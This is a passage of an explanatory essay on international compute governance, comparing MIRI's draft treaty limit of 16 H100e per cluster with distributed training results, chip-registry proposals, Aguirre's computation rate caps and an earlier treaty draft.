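*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, over ordinary internet connections. Anyone could contribute chips, and participants came and went during the run. On a test of general knowledge, the model scored slightly higher than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model trained in a conventional data center (67.1% against 65.6%), but it scored lower on most of the other tests. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half the draft treaty's absolute limit.

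This run shows that distance is less of an obstacle than it used to be, but it doesn't show that sites below 16 H100e could carry out such a run. Each participant was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 18 H100e, so each would have been a covered cluster on its own.

*Agora* (2026) reports a run with much smaller contributors. Over 40 days, 330 participants, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (pieces of text). They achieved 63% of the efficiency of H100s in a data center. Using the standard approximation of six operations per parameter for each token, the run took:

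6 × 8.6 billion × 500 billion ≈ 2.6 × 10^22 operations

This is above the threshold for approval but less than 3% of the level at which the draft bans training.

The evidence for larger runs comes from simulation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) found that a well-funded developer could exceed the draft's training limits by linking sites below 16 H100e over ordinary internet connections, though at a higher cost than in one data center. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, extrapolates from experiments with much smaller models and far fewer sites, so the estimates are less certain for larger runs. The general finding still weakens the draft's claim that its limit makes illegal runs impractically slow.

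Such a network would be illegal under the draft. Its sites perform a workload together, so they form one covered cluster however slow their connections are. But the sites would be hard to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that if developers can pool many small clusters, inspectors have to watch those clusters too, which could require very invasive monitoring.

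Rahman proposes an amendment that would also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay below 16 H100e and still hold a larger model than 16 H100s could. In the simulations, the amendment raised the cost of an illegal run of 10^25 operations by roughly half. It also required about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, which would give investigators more chances to find one.

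Rahman rates other countermeasures by how well they would work and how much they would burden everyone else. Limits on internet speed would be an extreme burden, and monitoring internet traffic would achieve very little. The more promising measures are a registry of chips with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice. Whistleblower programs suit this problem because operating hundreds of sites takes many employees, any of whom could report the project. These programs would work less well against a government that ran the network itself.

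The draft also restricts research on training methods that work outside monitored facilities. The restriction might slow further progress, but methods that work at a substantial scale would already have been published.

### Chips missing from the register

Smaller clusters are harder to find. According to the notes to the draft, data centers with 100,000 H100e are hard to hide, and intelligence agencies can probably find those with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find ones with 1,000, and those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. For small sites, investigators would have to rely on sales records, interviews with technicians and tips from employees.

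The book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, suggests that countries could declare their data centers in stages, starting with the largest. They might declare all those above 100,000 H100e within 10 days, then those above 10,000 within another 30 days. The workload would then grow with the inspectors' capacity, but a government would have more time to hide its smaller sites.

The draft would require tracking new chips from the factory onward. It would not require a register of "loose" chips, meaning those outside any covered cluster, because Scher and colleagues expect few to remain unaccounted for once countries have declared their clusters. Rahman's results suggest this omission is risky, because if small sites can work together, a thousand loose chips may matter as much as a small data center.

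A complete chip registry, like the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, would close much of this gap. But the cluster approach would then depend on ownership records much like those a holdings cap needs. It could use them just to find missing chips, without deciding whether a 30% shareholder counts as the owner.

Chips could eventually report their locations by exchanging signed messages with nearby servers, because the time a reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. Current chips lack the secure mechanisms this requires, and many could not get them through an update, so a regulator would have to track much of today's stock by other means for years.

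### A limit on the rate of computation

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes two limits that also apply regardless of who owns the chips. It would cap the total computation behind any AI model's output at 10^27 operations, and the rate at which an AI system computes at 10^20 operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s.

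The second cap applies to each system rather than to a company or a building, so a company with 1.5 million H100e could run nearly 15 independent systems, each at the limit. The regulator would have to decide which chips serve the same system, much as MIRI's draft requires it to decide which chips form one cluster.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* offer a way to decide which computation to count together. For each output, a developer would count all earlier computation that could have changed it, including the training of other models that supplied data. The rate would be the computation added between one output and the next, divided by the time between them. The computation of a thousand AI agents would count together if they build on one another's results, even in different data centers, but not if they answer unrelated customers.

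This comes closer than a cluster limit to restricting AI labor, which can do research without any large training run, but it would be much harder to measure. The count stops wherever a person makes a significant change to the input, so a company could have two groups of agents counted separately by having an employee rewrite what passes between them. The training cap would also miss most experiments, because models that people try and then discard don't count.

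In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes requiring companies to report systems above 10^18 operations per second, or about 1,000 H100s. Chips in clusters above that speed would need regular permission from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold them. He argues that this would be minimally invasive, because only a few large companies would have to cooperate and the governor would not see data or models. He also acknowledges that faster chips would bring ever smaller clusters under the rules, and that better algorithms might make the caps too loose.

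### The earlier treaty on a global compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, contains an older and simpler draft. Despite the name, its cap is a per-run threshold. Countries would ban AI systems that took more than 10^24 operations to develop and regulate those above 10^21. They would review the upper threshold every year.

Their treaty doesn't limit clusters or what one actor may hold. Countries would report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" and negotiate an international agency to enforce the rules. Because the text doesn't define "large", one country might report only sites with 10,000 chips while another reported sites with 100. MIRI's definition specifies a number, and most of the difficulties described above come from trying to apply it.

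### Too low, too intrusive or out of reach

Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit of 16 H100s to fit their training limit, which is far below 10^26 operations. Sixteen H100s would need about 200 years to perform that many operations, so the cluster limit can look absurdly low to anyone who thinks only the largest training runs are dangerous. They argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that better algorithms will produce more capable models from the same amount of training.

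They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the equivalent of today's 16 H100e would be:

16 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.6 H100e after three years

Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They propose the research restrictions partly to avoid this. The limit therefore makes most sense as part of the whole agreement, and someone who rejects those restrictions has less reason to accept 16 as a lasting limit.

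Others at MIRI would set a lower limit. *Article II*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that 16 is twice what the book called clearly safe. In reply to the objection that governments should not control how many chips individuals own, it concedes that a limit of eight would hamper some people's projects. It argues that this harm is small because nine H100s cost at least $270,000, whereas "erring too high means everyone dies". That argument depends on MIRI's view of the danger, and a reader who expects a smaller or more gradual risk would have to give more weight to the loss of privacy and research.

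Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think an unregulated race is worse because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of a few people. They also point out that governments already inspect private businesses. Every American nuclear power plant, for example, has resident inspectors. To make the agreement acceptable to armies and intelligence agencies, the draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though rival governments might trust those sites least.

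MIRI disputes the political objection least. It writes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, but that it can appear suddenly, for instance after an alarming near miss. It also lists the agreement's drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI and the loss of the American lead. In response to the worry that countries outside the agreement would race ahead, MIRI says a coalition could detect and deter them if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access.

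MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. In the first stage, the United States and China would each track AI hardware at home, share limited information and promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Binding limits on training would come only after the two countries had jointly tested ways to verify them. Even if the negotiations failed, a country could use its chip records from the first stage to enforce a holdings cap on its own companies.
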